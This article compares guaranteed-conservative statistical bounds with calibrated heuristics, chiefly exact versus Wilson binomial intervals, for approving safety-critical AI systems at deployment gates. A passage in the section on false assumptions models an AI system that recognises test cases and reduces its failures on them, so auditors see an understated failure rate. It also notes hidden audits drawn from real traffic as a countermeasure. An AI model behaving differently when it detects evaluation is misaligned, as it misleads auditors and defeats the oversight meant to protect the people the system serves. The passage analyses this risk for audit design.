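# Guaranteed-conservative methods or well-calibrated heuristics for safety-critical AI

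## What guarantees and calibration promise, and how each can mislead

Before an organisation deploys an AI system whose mistakes can hurt people, someone has to judge whether it fails rarely enough. Testers can't observe the true failure rate, so they need a method to infer something about it from a sample of trials. Two kinds of method do this. A *guaranteed-conservative method* has a mathematical proof that its error rate stays within a stated limit whenever its assumptions hold, but it is usually more cautious as a result. A *calibrated heuristic* has no such worst-case proof, but its stated error rates match those observed in testing.

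The choice between guarantees and calibration matters at a *deployment gate*, a rule that approves a system only if an estimate or bound of its risk is below a set tolerance. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) describes such a gate for AI regulation. An auditor runs $n$ trials, counts the failures, computes an upper bound on the failure rate, and certifies the system only if the bound does not exceed the threshold. If the threshold is 1% and the bound has 95% confidence, the bound after $n$ trials without a failure is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which first drops below 1% at $n = 299$. The auditor would therefore approve a system that completed 299 trials without a failure, but would refuse it if even one of those trials failed.

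A gate makes a *false approval* when it passes a system whose true risk exceeds the tolerance, and a *false refusal* when it rejects one whose true risk is within it. The 299-trial gate rarely makes false approvals, and a system that fails 2% of the time has only about a 0.2% chance of passing. But a system that fails 0.5% of the time, half the tolerance, has only a 22% chance of completing the trials without a failure, so the gate will usually reject it.

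Regulators already use gates like this. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested software that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The trial had to rule out a sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the software flags) below 75%. The software flagged 173 of 198 diseased patients, or 87.4%, with a lower confidence bound of 81.1%. The estimate also exceeded the trial's 85% target, although the lower bound did not. The US Food and Drug Administration authorized the product,
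 the first autonomous diagnostic AI it had allowed on the market.

### Coverage, in the worst case and on average

*Coverage* is how often a method's intervals contain the true value over repeated use. The *nominal level* is the method's stated coverage. If a thousand laboratories each compute a 95% interval and 880 of the intervals contain the true value, the nominal level is 95% and the coverage is 88%. Statisticians call such a method over-confident. If 990 had contained the true value, the method would be conservative. Nobody can tell from a single interval whether it is one of the misses.

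Coverage can also depend on the true value being estimated. Suppose a method's intervals contain the true failure rate 99% of the time when that rate is high and 91% of the time when it is low. Its coverage averages 95% over the two cases, but its worst-case coverage is 91%. For a simple proportion, the coverage of the exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval never falls below the nominal level, while the coverage of the Wilson interval is close to that level on average.

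Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, sets out the case for taking "95%" to mean average coverage. The worst coverage often occurs near proportions of 0 or 1, which may not interest the user, and many standard statistical methods reach their stated level only on average. The first point is much weaker in safety work, where the failure rates people care about are near zero. Intervals can also meet an average-coverage requirement and still be poor. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) works out the shortest 90% intervals for ten trials that meet such a requirement, and the interval is 0.34 to 0.66 for both three successes and seven. If the requirement has to hold on average within narrower and narrower slices of the range of proportions, the best intervals converge on Clopper-Pearson.

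Averaging over inputs raises a similar problem. *Marginal coverage* is coverage averaged over all inputs, and *conditional coverage* is coverage within a particular group or kind of input. A method that covers 96% of adults and 76% of children has 95% marginal coverage if one patient in twenty is a child.

### Calibration

Calibration is the corresponding idea for stated probabilities. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a model that reads retinal scans and attaches a probability of disease to each. If the model is calibrated, eight in ten of the scans it marks "80%" show disease. If only six in ten do, it is over-confident. Calibration is useful to a doctor, who would treat a 0.1% chance of disease differently from a 30% chance, even though both patients are probably free of the disease.

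A model can be calibrated without being useful. If a fifth of patients have a disease, a model that predicts 20% for every patient is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the doctor identify who is sick. Calibration is also measured only on the data tested, and Rudner and Toner stress that nothing ensures a model calibrated in the laboratory will stay calibrated on meaningfully different data.

### What a guarantee assumes

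Most statistical guarantees require test cases drawn independently from the population of cases the system will handle in use. Some require only *exchangeability*, a weaker condition under which reordering the data doesn't change their joint probability. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, since an ace on the first card makes an ace on the second less likely. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that turns any model's outputs into sets or intervals with guaranteed coverage, requires only exchangeability.

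*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a method was tested or tuned on and the data it is used on. Rudner and Toner's example is a self-driving car trained in San Francisco and sent to Boston in winter. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) warns that "distribution-free", a common description of conformal guarantees, does not mean they protect against such shift. The term means only that the data may follow a distribution of any shape, and new cases must still come from the same distribution as the old ones. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) point out in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that slow drift over time is enough to break exchangeability, and they develop weighted versions of conformal prediction that lose less coverage when it happens.

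deVadoss gives a simple limit on how much a shift in a system's work can change its failure rate. If the work is divided into contexts, each with its own failure rate, a change in the mix changes the overall rate by at most the share of work that moved, multiplied by the gap between the failure rates of the best and worst contexts. For example, a system might fail on 0.5% of easy tasks and 5% of hard ones. Tested on a mix with 10% hard tasks, it fails 0.95% of the time and meets a 1% tolerance. If 30% of the tasks in real use are hard, it fails 1.85% of the time. A fifth of the work moved and the gap is 4.5 points, so the limit is 0.9 points, which equals the actual increase.

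The eye-disease software shows the effect in practice, though other factors also contributed. An almost identical version had a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory study, compared with 87% in the clinics. Part of the drop probably came from the photographs, which clinic staff took after four hours of training. Part came from a stricter reference standard, since the expert graders in the trial used wider, stereoscopic images. Of the 198 participants with the disease, 101 came from a deliberate effort to recruit people with poorly controlled blood sugar, so the trial's sample was not a random draw from the clinics' patients. The software caught every case above a certain severity, so if that effort brought in more severe cases, the 81.1% bound may be slightly too high for the clinics' patients in general.

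### Four ways to mislead

A method can mislead a decision-maker if its bounds miss the true value more often than stated, are so wide that they cause false refusals or unnecessary testing, apply to a different quantity from the one the decision depends on, or rest on false assumptions. A proof rules out only the first problem, and only while its assumptions hold.

When language models are asked for intervals around their own answers, the intervals miss too often. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) gave several small models estimation puzzles, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The models' 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time. Asking for more confidence hardly helped. GPT-4o-mini's intervals covered 63% of answers at a nominal 90% and 64% at a nominal 99%. Larger models do better but still fall short. In *QuantSightBench*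 (2026), a forecasting test, the best model's 90% intervals covered 79.1% of outcomes. Epstein and colleagues tried a conformal correction, which measures on held-out questions how far the intervals fall short, then widens all of them accordingly. This raised observed coverage to about 99% and came with a proof of coverage that holds as long as new questions resemble the held-out ones.

A valid bound can be too wide. The 299-trial gate has a valid bound but still rejects most systems that fail at half the permitted rate. More trials would help, but they take money and time, and stricter guarantees require more of them. deVadoss considers a regulator who halves the permitted chance of certifying a bad system each time a withdrawn system reapplies, so that the total chance of ever certifying a bad one stays bounded. Lowering that chance from 5% to 2.5% raises the number of clean trials needed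 from 299 to 368. If the audit stays at 299 trials, no system can pass, however good.

Refusing a system has consequences because something else must do the work. deVadoss shows that if the fallback fails less often than the system, withdrawing the system scores better on any measure that counts only the system's failures, whatever the fallback costs. If the system fails on 3% of tasks and human staff on 1%, withdrawal prevents two failures per hundred tasks, but it is worthwhile only if having people handle those hundred tasks costs less than the two failures. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a US research workshop report, records a related concern that systems designed around exaggerated worst cases could become overly cautious and so less safe.

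A correct bound on the wrong quantity is easy to miss because the calculation itself is right. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST, the US standards agency, says in its summary of that work, *New Report*, that two models can differ significantly in the first but not in the second. A buyer who wants to know how well a model will answer next year's questions needs the second, which has larger error bars.

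An average over users can also hide a much higher failure rate in a small group. By deVadoss's formula, if the tolerance is 1% and most people see a failure rate of 0.5%, a group of up to 5% of users can have a 10% failure rate while the overall rate stays within tolerance. Certifying the group separately requires enough samples from that group, so if it makes up 1% of users, an ordinary random sample must be a hundred times the size of the audit the group itself needs.

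Sometimes the bound covers only part of the system. *READY or Not* (2026) evaluates agents that settle some clinical cases alone and send the rest to a reviewer. Its 95% lower bound applies to the cases the agent settles, while the reviewers' success rate is assumed, with no allowance for uncertainty. Another limit is that the usual conformal guarantee averages over all the calibration samples a hospital might have drawn. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) objects that a hospital has only one sample, and an unlucky one can leave its patients with poor coverage.

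**A guarantee can rest on false assumptions.** The 299-trial calculation assumes that the developer fixed the number of trials beforehand. A developer who keeps testing and stops as soon as the bound looks good enough gets many chances at a lucky result. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) fixes this with a bound that holds at all times simultaneously, so the developer can check it after every trial. It limits the chance that the next session produces a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. It doesn't measure how often known kinds recur, so it complements an ordinary failure-rate bound. In its basic form, it still requires independent draws from the population the system will encounter in use.

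A system that can recognise a test breaks the assumption in a worse way. In deVadoss's model, a system with true failure rate $p$ recognises a share $d$ of test cases and cuts its failures on those by a fraction $e$, so the auditor sees a failure rate of $p(1 - de)$. If $p$ = 2%, $d$ = 0.8 and $e$ = 0.9, the auditor sees 0.56%, and the chance of passing 299 trials rises from 0.2% to about 19%. deVadoss proposes drawing the audit cases secretly from real traffic, which works only if someone can judge the outcomes afterwards.

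When an assumption behind a guarantee is false, the guarantee is lost, but the answer may still be right. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose certifying AI systems with a tool that estimates how often small random changes to an input flip a model's answer. The proof requires certain confidence scores to follow a normal distribution, and the scores often do not when the changes are typing errors in text. Yet in an exhaustive check, the tool estimated 94.44% and 93.94% where the true values were 94.61% and 93.84%. Levy and Perl would still withhold the certificate. The two close matches are encouraging, but they are the kind of evidence a calibrated heuristic offers, and one would want much more of it before relying on the tool.

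### What each error costs

In a hypothetical example of the trade-off, 80 of 100 candidate systems are acceptable and 20 are not. Gate A uses a guaranteed-conservative bound, and gate B uses a calibrated heuristic.

| | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable systems approved | 20 | 70 |
| Acceptable systems refused (false refusals) | 60 | 10 |
| Bad systems approved (false approvals) | 0 | 1 |
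| Bad systems refused | 20 | 19 |

Gate B avoids 50 false refusals but makes one false approval, so it is better only if a false approval is less than 50 times as bad as a false refusal. That is clearly the case for a tool that sorts customer email, but in software that controls a chemical plant, a false approval seems far more than 50 times as bad.

This is *expected-cost* reasoning, which weighs each error by its frequency and severity and picks the gate with the smaller total. It requires knowing what share of candidates are acceptable. If only half are acceptable and both gates' error rates stay the same, the break-even ratio falls from 50 to 12.5. Developers and regulators seldom know that share, especially for a new kind of system.

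*Minimax* reasoning does without it. It compares the gates' expected costs on the kind of system each handles worst, and picks the gate with the lower one. Gate A does worst on acceptable systems, of which it refuses 75%. If false approvals are bad enough, gate B does worst on bad systems, of which it approves 5%. Minimax therefore favors B only while a false approval is less than 15 times as bad as a false refusal. Between 15 and 50 times, minimax favors A, while the expected-cost rule favors B. The result also depends on what minimax is applied to. Someone who applied it to single outcomes, and thought a false approval worse than a false refusal, would never approve anything, since any approval might be false.

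## Estimating a failure rate: the exact interval against Wilson's

The simplest place to compare a guarantee with a calibrated heuristic is a pass-or-fail test. A tester runs $n$ trials of a system and counts $X$ failures. If the trials are independent and each fails with the same probability $p$, the count follows a binomial distribution, in which the probability of exactly $k$ failures is

$$\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

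The tester knows $n$ and $X$ and wants an interval for $p$. The formula assumes independence, which can fail, for instance when several benchmark questions share one passage of text. Under that assumption the formula is exact, so anyone can calculate a method's coverage at every value of $p$ without simulations or real data. Statisticians therefore agree on each method's coverage, but they disagree about which interval to use, mostly because they disagree about what "95%" ought to mean.

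### Building the intervals

Most introductory textbooks teach the Wald interval. The observed failure rate $\hat p = X/n$ varies from one set of trials to the next, with a standard deviation (its *standard error*) of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. In large samples $\hat p$ roughly follows a normal distribution, so it lands within $z = 1.96$ standard errors of $p$ about 95% of the time. The standard error depends on the unknown $p$, and the Wald interval simply puts $\hat p$ in its place:

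$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}.$$

This substitution gives badly wrong intervals when failures are rare. After zero failures, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 0. A gate that used the Wald interval would approve any system after one trial without a failure.

Edwin Wilson's interval, from 1927, leaves the unknown $p$ in the standard error. It keeps every value of $p$ for which

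$$|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}.$$

Squaring both sides and collecting terms gives a quadratic inequality, $(n+z^2)p^2 - (2X+z^2)p + X^2/n \le 0$, and its two roots are the ends of the interval:

$$\frac{X+z^2/2}{n+z^2} \pm \frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p)+z^2/4}.$$

Since $z^2$ is about 4, the midpoint is close to $(X+2)/(n+4)$, the failure rate the tester would have seen with two extra failures and two extra successes. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, turned this into a teaching shortcut, which adds two failures and two successes to the data and then uses the Wald formula. Statisticians now call the result the Agresti-Coull interval.

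The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, uses the binomial distribution directly instead of a normal approximation. Its upper limit is the value of $p$ at which $X$ or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower limit is the value at which $X$ or more would. After one failure in ten trials, the upper limit solves $(1-p)^{10} + 10p(1-p)^9 = 0.025$, which gives 44.5%, and the lower limit solves $1-(1-p)^{10} = 0.025$, which gives 0.25%. The interval can fall entirely below or entirely above the true $p$ only if the count lands in the corresponding tail, and each tail has a probability of at most 2.5%. The interval therefore misses $p$ at most 5% of the time, whatever $p$ is.

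The table gives 95% intervals, in percent, for zero and one failures, with lower limits cut off at zero. It includes the mid-P interval, a variant of the exact interval.

| | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0 to 0 | 0 to 28.6 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 2.95 |
| Exact | 0 to 30.8 | 0.3 to 44.5 | 0 to 3.62 | 0.03 to 5.45 |
| Wilson | 0 to 27.8 | 1.8 to 40.4 | 0 to 3.70 | 0.18 to 5.45 |
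| Agresti-Coull | 0 to 32.6 | 0 to 42.9 | 0 to 4.56 | 0 to 6.10 |
| Mid-P | 0 to 25.9 | 0.5 to 40.3 | 0 to 2.95 | 0.05 to 4.83 |

With ten trials, Wilson's upper limits are three or four percentage points below the exact ones. With a hundred trials they nearly agree, and Wilson's is slightly higher after zero failures. The two zero-failure limits cross at 46 trials. The lower limits don't converge in the same way. After one failure in a hundred trials, Wilson's is still seven times the exact one.

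### Why the exact interval over-covers

Suppose a system fails 10% of the time and a tester runs ten trials. The chance of exactly three failures is 5.7%, and the chance of four or more is 1.3%. The exact interval starts at 6.7% for three failures and 12.2% for four, so it misses the true rate only when there are four or more failures, and its coverage is 98.7%. Wilson's interval starts at 10.8% for three failures, so it misses in that case too, and its coverage is 93.0%.

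No sensible interval can have exactly 95% coverage here, because the interval for an outcome such as three failures either contains 10% or doesn't, so all of that outcome's probability counts towards coverage or none of it does. The exact method always errs on the cautious side, so its coverage is above 95% almost everywhere. Wilson's coverage is sometimes above 95% and sometimes below, and the errors largely cancel. (The Wald interval has 65% coverage in this example, mainly because it excludes 10% whenever there are no failures, which happens 35% of the time.) As $p$ changes, coverage changes smoothly until $p$ crosses the end of one of the possible intervals, then jumps, so a graph of coverage against $p$ looks like the edge of a saw.

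The mid-P interval reduces the over-coverage by counting only half the probability of the observed number of failures, $X$, in each tail. Its upper limit is the $p$ at which the probability of fewer than $X$ failures, plus half the probability of exactly $X$, equals 2.5%. The calculation is otherwise the same as for the exact interval, but coverage is no longer guaranteed to be at least 95%.

### The case for Wilson

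Agresti and Coull averaged the coverage of nominal 95% intervals over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1, weighted equally. They also calculated the share of that range where coverage is between 93% and 97%. All figures below are percentages.

| Trials | Mean coverage: exact | Wilson | Wald | Mid-P | Share of range near 95%: exact | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.0 | 95.5 | 64.1 | 97.8 | 0 | 46.3 |
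| 30 | 97.3 | 95.2 | 87.5 | 95.8 | 39.5 | 88.2 |
| 50 | 96.9 | 95.2 | 90.1 | 95.5 | 61.5 | 93.9 |
| 100 | 96.5 | 95.1 | 92.2 | 95.3 | 83.0 | 96.8 |

The average coverage of Wilson's interval is within half a percentage point of 95% even with five trials. At each tabulated sample size, its coverage was closer to 95% than the exact interval's over more than 90% of the range of possible failure rates. Giving more weight to failure rates near 50%, or to those around 10%, produced a similar pattern.

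The Wald interval does far worse, and more data doesn't reliably improve its coverage. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, took a true rate of 0.5%, a plausible failure rate for an industrial product. The Wald interval's coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 trials, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The extra trial moves the upper limit for one failure from just above 0.5% to just below it, so the interval from a test with exactly one failure no longer contains the true rate. Brown and colleagues also collected the rules that eleven popular textbooks give for when the Wald interval is safe, such as having at least five expected failures and five expected successes. Coverage can still be as low as 87.5% when that rule is met, even in very large samples.

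Few statisticians now defend the Wald interval, so the remaining question is whether to prefer Wilson's interval to the exact one. Agresti and Coull think most practitioners take "95%" to mean average coverage, not worst-case coverage. On that reading, an exact interval labelled 95% is really a 97% or 99% interval. "For most applications", they prefer a shorter interval whose coverage is usually close to 95%.

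This seems right for a team that runs hundreds of evaluations with success rates spread across the whole range. It is less convincing for safety-critical systems, because weighting all rates from 0 to 1 equally gives failure rates below 1% only 1% of the weight.

### Very low failure rates

Agresti and Coull report that the coverage of Wilson's 95% interval falls well below 95% at some failure rates near zero. With ten trials, it drops to 83.5% at a failure rate of about 1.8%. With a hundred trials, it drops to 83.8% at about 0.2%. As the number of trials grows, this dip moves closer to zero, and the coverage there approaches 83.8%.

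The cause is the lower limit after a single failure, which is 0.177% with a hundred trials. If the true rate is just below that limit, the interval contains the true rate only when there are no failures, which has probability $(1-0.00177)^{100}$, or 83.8%. If the true rate is just above the limit, the one-failure interval contains it too, and coverage jumps to almost 99%.

Agresti and Coull note that when $n = 100$, the coverage of Wilson's interval is below 90% over only 0.2% of the range. Half of that 0.2% lies at the bottom of the scale, however, where it takes up about 9% of the failure rates between 0 and 1%. A direct calculation for rates between 0 and 1%, again with equal weights, gives an average coverage of about 94% for Wilson's interval and 99% for the exact one. So for safe systems, Wilson's interval is still close to nominal on average, though its coverage falls below 90% at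 some failure rates. The exact interval is even more conservative here than elsewhere. It allows a 2.5% chance of missing on each side, but when $p$ is this small the upper limit can't fall below it, so the interval can miss on only one side.

Whether Wilson's poor coverage at very low failure rates matters depends on the direction of the misses. A system that fails 0.17% of the time has about a 16% chance of failing at least once in a hundred trials. After one failure, Wilson's interval runs from 0.18% to 5.45%, entirely above the true rate. The interval can't fall entirely below the true rate, because its upper limit is 3.70% even when the system passes every trial. Every miss at this failure rate therefore overstates the risk, which is unfair to the developer but doesn't lead anyone to approve a dangerous system.

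The lower limit does matter to a regulator who wants proof of harm before acting. If the regulator withdraws any product whose failure rate has a lower limit above the tolerance, Wilson's interval could give a product just inside the tolerance a 16% chance of withdrawal, rather than the nominal 2.5%. Agresti and Coull suggest an easy fix, which is to replace the lower limit after one failure with $0.051/n$. This raises the minimum coverage in large samples to 89.5%. Brown and colleagues make similar replacements for the first two or three failure counts. The Agresti-Coull interval avoids the deep dip in coverage because its lower limit is zero after one failure, and its coverage never falls below 92% with more than ten trials. But Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, found it the longest on average of the five approximate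 intervals they compared. With no failures or only a few in a hundred trials, its upper limit is higher than even the exact interval's.

### What exactness costs

Thulin calculated how much length the guarantee adds to the exact interval. On average, the exact interval is about $1/n$ longer than Wilson's interval or the Jeffreys interval (a Bayesian interval with coverage similar to Wilson's), which is about one percentage point with a hundred trials. To a close approximation, this difference depends on neither the true rate nor the confidence level.

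In general, the exact interval needs more trials than the Jeffreys interval to reach the same average length, and the extra number is roughly two divided by that length. It is about 40 for a length of 0.05 (five percentage points) and 100 for 0.02. At a length of 0.05, the Jeffreys interval needs about 1,540 trials if the true rate is near 50%, so 40 more is an increase of under 3%. If the true rate is near 5%, it needs only about 290, and the same 40 trials add 14%. The extra trials hardly matter if each is an automated query, but they do if each is a patient or a crash test.

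Thulin also examined how far the coverage of approximate intervals can fall below the nominal 95%. With 250 trials and true rates between 1% and 99%, the lowest coverage is about 93% for Wilson's interval, 94% for the Agresti-Coull interval and 88% for the Jeffreys interval. (At that sample size, Wilson's coverage is lowest at a true rate of 0.07%, which is outside this range.) Even with 2,000 trials, the Wilson and Jeffreys minimums don't exceed 94%. Raising an approximate interval's nominal level until its lowest coverage reaches 95% would make it safe, but this is inefficient. In Thulin's example, a Jeffreys interval adjusted in this way needs 186 more trials than the exact interval to achieve the same average length, so a method designed to guarantee coverage is the better choice when a guarantee is needed.

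### Should 95% mean at least 95%?

Brown and colleagues called the exact interval "wastefully conservative." They recommended Wilson's interval or the Jeffreys interval for 40 or fewer trials and the Agresti-Coull interval for more. Two of the replies published with their paper defended guaranteed coverage.

George Casella objected to presenting an interval that doesn't keep its stated level: "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Casella argued that computers can find shorter intervals that still have the guarantee, so there is no reason to settle for a formula that lacks it. Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta disputed the premise that covering too often is as bad as covering too rarely. They said anyone would rather hire a fortune teller who is right more often than advertised than one who is right less often. They then measured the average length of two guaranteed intervals that are less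 conservative than Clopper and Pearson's. With 25 trials, both were shorter on average than Wilson's when the true rate was below 10% or above 90%. The Jeffreys interval was shorter than both, but by at most 2.5 percentage points.

In their rejoinder, Brown and colleagues wrote that the intervals Corcoran and Mehta favored could be 8% to 10% longer than Wilson's or the Jeffreys interval, a difference they didn't consider negligible. They mainly argued that "95%" already means "about 95%" in most other statistical work, where the models themselves are only approximately true. They conceded that the binomial model is unusual because it can hold very precisely.

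That concession matters in a laboratory, where a tester can draw cases at random and has a binomial count. In deployment, the reply looks stronger. With a hundred trials, switching between the exact interval and Wilson's moves the zero-failure upper limit by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A change in the mix of tasks can easily double the failure rate, so the exact interval's guarantee, though real, protects against one of the smaller errors in the estimate.

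The shorter guaranteed intervals are shorter because they can divide the 5% unevenly between the two ends. Agresti and Min (2001), in *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions*, recommend building intervals this way for a range of problems with discrete data, because a single two-sided test wastes less of the 5% than two one-sided tests at 2.5% each. But Thulin points out that the 90% version of the shortest such interval doesn't always fit inside the 95% version. Dividing the 5% more freely also doesn't help a deployment gate, which uses only the upper end. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* notes that if each end must keep its own guarantee, Clopper and Pearson's interval is the shortest on average.

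### Upper limits on their own

An interval can have good two-sided coverage even if one end misses too often and the other too rarely, because the two errors offset each other. They don't offset each other for a gate that uses only one end. For this reason, Thulin left Wilson's method out of the comparison of one-sided bounds, citing a 2005 analysis in which Tony Cai found its one-sided performance very poor.

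Wilson's errors are lopsided, though, because the formula pulls the midpoint of the interval toward 50%. At low failure rates both ends tend to be too high, so the true rate falls below the lower end too often, as in the dips above, and above the upper end too rarely. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* shows this for 97.5% upper bounds with 20 trials, where Wilson's coverage is mostly above nominal when $p$ is small and mostly below it when $p$ is large. Liu and Kott (2009) found the same pattern in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, which compared ten kinds of 95% bound with 30 trials. They plotted lower bounds on success rates, which are equivalent to upper bounds on failure rates. When the success rate was near 100%, Wilson's bound over-covered, though less than the exact one.

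So for rare failures, Wilson's upper bound is conservative on average, but not at every failure rate. For a one-sided 95% bound, $z$ is 1.645 and the zero-failure limit is $2.71/(n+2.71)$, which is lower than the exact limit. If the true rate is just above Wilson's limit, a test with no failures gives a bound below the true rate. The resulting coverage is 92.5% with 30 trials and approaches 93.3% as the number of trials grows. These shortfalls are much smaller than the dips at the lower end, but they are dangerous because the bound understates the failure rate.

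Methods designed for one-sided use don't necessarily do better here. Cai's bound corrects for the lopsided shape of the binomial distribution, and Liu and Kott rate it among the best overall. But with 30 trials, its coverage falls below 90% for failure rates just above 6.5%. The bound Liu and Kott propose has a minimum coverage of 90.1%.

Any reasonable upper bound also has a range of true failure rates for which it cannot be too low. The bound is lowest after zero failures, so it exceeds any true rate below that value, whatever happens in the test. For the exact bound with 30 trials, this covers every failure rate up to 9.5%. High coverage in this range is not evidence of a good method. A method used for a gate should be judged by its coverage at the tolerance.

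### Zero failures and the rule of three

Most systems that reach a strict gate will have few failures or none. After zero failures, the exact one-sided 95% bound is the one the 299-trial gate uses, the value of $p$ at which $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.00$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If *n* trials produce no failures, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which is known as the *rule of three*. The rule always errs on the cautious side. After 100 trials without a failure it gives 3%, against an exact bound of 2.95%, and after ten it gives 30% against 25.9%. For the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, the constant is 3.69 instead of 3. Supporting a failure rate of at most 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, 0.1% takes 3,000, and one in a million takes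 3 million. Estimates of how many miles a driverless car must cover to show that it is safe use the same arithmetic.

Other bounds would let a system pass a gate sooner. The table shows each of them for a gate with a 1% tolerance and 95% one-sided confidence.

| Bound | Trials needed | Failures allowed | Chance of approving a system that fails 1% of the time | Chance of approving one that fails 0.5% of the time |
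|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-P | 230 | 0 | 9.9% | 32% |
| Wilson | 268 | 0 | 6.8% | 26% |
| Exact | 299 | 0 | 5.0% | 22% |
| Agresti-Coull | 324 | 0 | 3.9% | 20% |
| Exact | 473 | 1 | 5.0% | 32% |

The mid-P bound does worst at keeping bad systems out. A system that fails slightly more than 1% of the time has almost a 10% chance of approval, twice the stated figure. After a test with zero failures, mid-P counts only half the probability of that result, so it sets the bound at a failure rate that would still produce a clean test 10% of the time. Mid-P does have good coverage when averaged over a narrow range of failure rates, as *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* reports. But a gate has a single tolerance, and here it falls at the point in the range where coverage is worst.

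The exact bound is less conservative in a gate than its reputation suggests, for the same reason. It over-covers because the true rate usually lies between the jumps in its coverage. A gate's designer can choose the number of trials so that the tolerance falls right at a jump, where coverage is almost exactly 95%. The 299-trial gate therefore uses almost all of its 5% error allowance.

Wilson's bound needs 31 fewer trials than the exact one and approves slightly more good systems, but its false-approval risk at the tolerance is 6.8%. That may be acceptable for a low-stakes product. But a developer worried about false refusals would do better to run more trials and allow one failure. An exact gate that permits one failure in 473 trials approves the system that fails 0.5% of the time as often as the mid-P gate does, and its false-approval risk stays at 5%. As with the 299-trial gate, the developer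 has to fix the number of trials in advance.

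## Error bars on language model tests

The calculations so far assume that trials are independent and their outcomes are known. Tests of language models often violate both assumptions, because questions come in related groups and another model frequently marks the answers. The tests also tend to be small, since good questions are expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the example of CUAD, a contract-reading benchmark whose 510 documents cost about $2 million to produce. FrontierMath has about 300 mathematics problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

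### Small tests with independent questions

Developers who report error bars mostly rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. For pass-or-fail questions, this gives the Wald interval. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, and for each one simulated 200 tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95% CLT interval covered the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Wilson's interval and a simple Bayesian interval stayed near 95% coverage at every test size, while the exact interval covered the true accuracy too often. Bowyer and colleagues accept CLT intervals for benchmarks with thousands of questions. That seems right only when failures are common, because the Wald interval is erratic at low failure rates.

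Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran a larger comparison to choose the default methods for the evalstats software toolkit. The synthetic part simulated 2,000 tests for each combination of pass rate and test size, using twelve pass rates from 2% to 98% and tests of up to 100 questions. The real-data part used outputs from 15 model-benchmark pairs in the OpenEval collection and from six models run on nine benchmarks. Arawjo drew small random subsets of each benchmark and treated the score on the full benchmark as the true score.

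The comparison ranks intervals by their *interval score*, which is the interval's width plus a penalty if it misses the true value. Lower scores are better. At the 95% level, the penalty is 40 times the distance between the true value and the nearer end of the interval, so missing by one percentage point adds as much to the score as 40 points of extra width. The "worst cell" is the combination of pass rate and test size with the lowest coverage. Coverage is in percent, and widths and scores are in percentage points.

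| Interval | Synthetic: coverage | Worst cell | Width | Score | Real: coverage | Width | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 95.3 | 90.8 | 20.9 | 24.4 | 95.8 | 24.6 | 28.5 |
| Jeffreys | 95.6 | 89.0 | 20.2 | 23.9 | 95.6 | 24.4 | 28.9 |
| Exact | 97.6 | 95.0 | 23.0 | 24.8 | 97.5 | 27.2 | 29.4 |
| Wald | 82.6 | 16.6 | 18.2 | 44.1 | 90.6 | 24.0 | 43.1 |

Arawjo recommends Wilson's interval. The Jeffreys interval scored slightly better on synthetic data, but Arawjo preferred a non-Bayesian method for consistency. The exact interval is about 10% wider than Wilson's, but its score is only 2% to 3% worse because it misses less often. If the score's penalty for a miss were 25% larger on the synthetic data, or 50% larger on the real data, the exact interval would score better than Wilson's. Someone who thinks misses are especially serious could reasonably choose the exact interval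 on this evidence.

The worst-cell figure also makes Wilson look slightly better than it is, because Arawjo tested no cells with a failure rate below 2%, where Wilson's coverage dips lowest.

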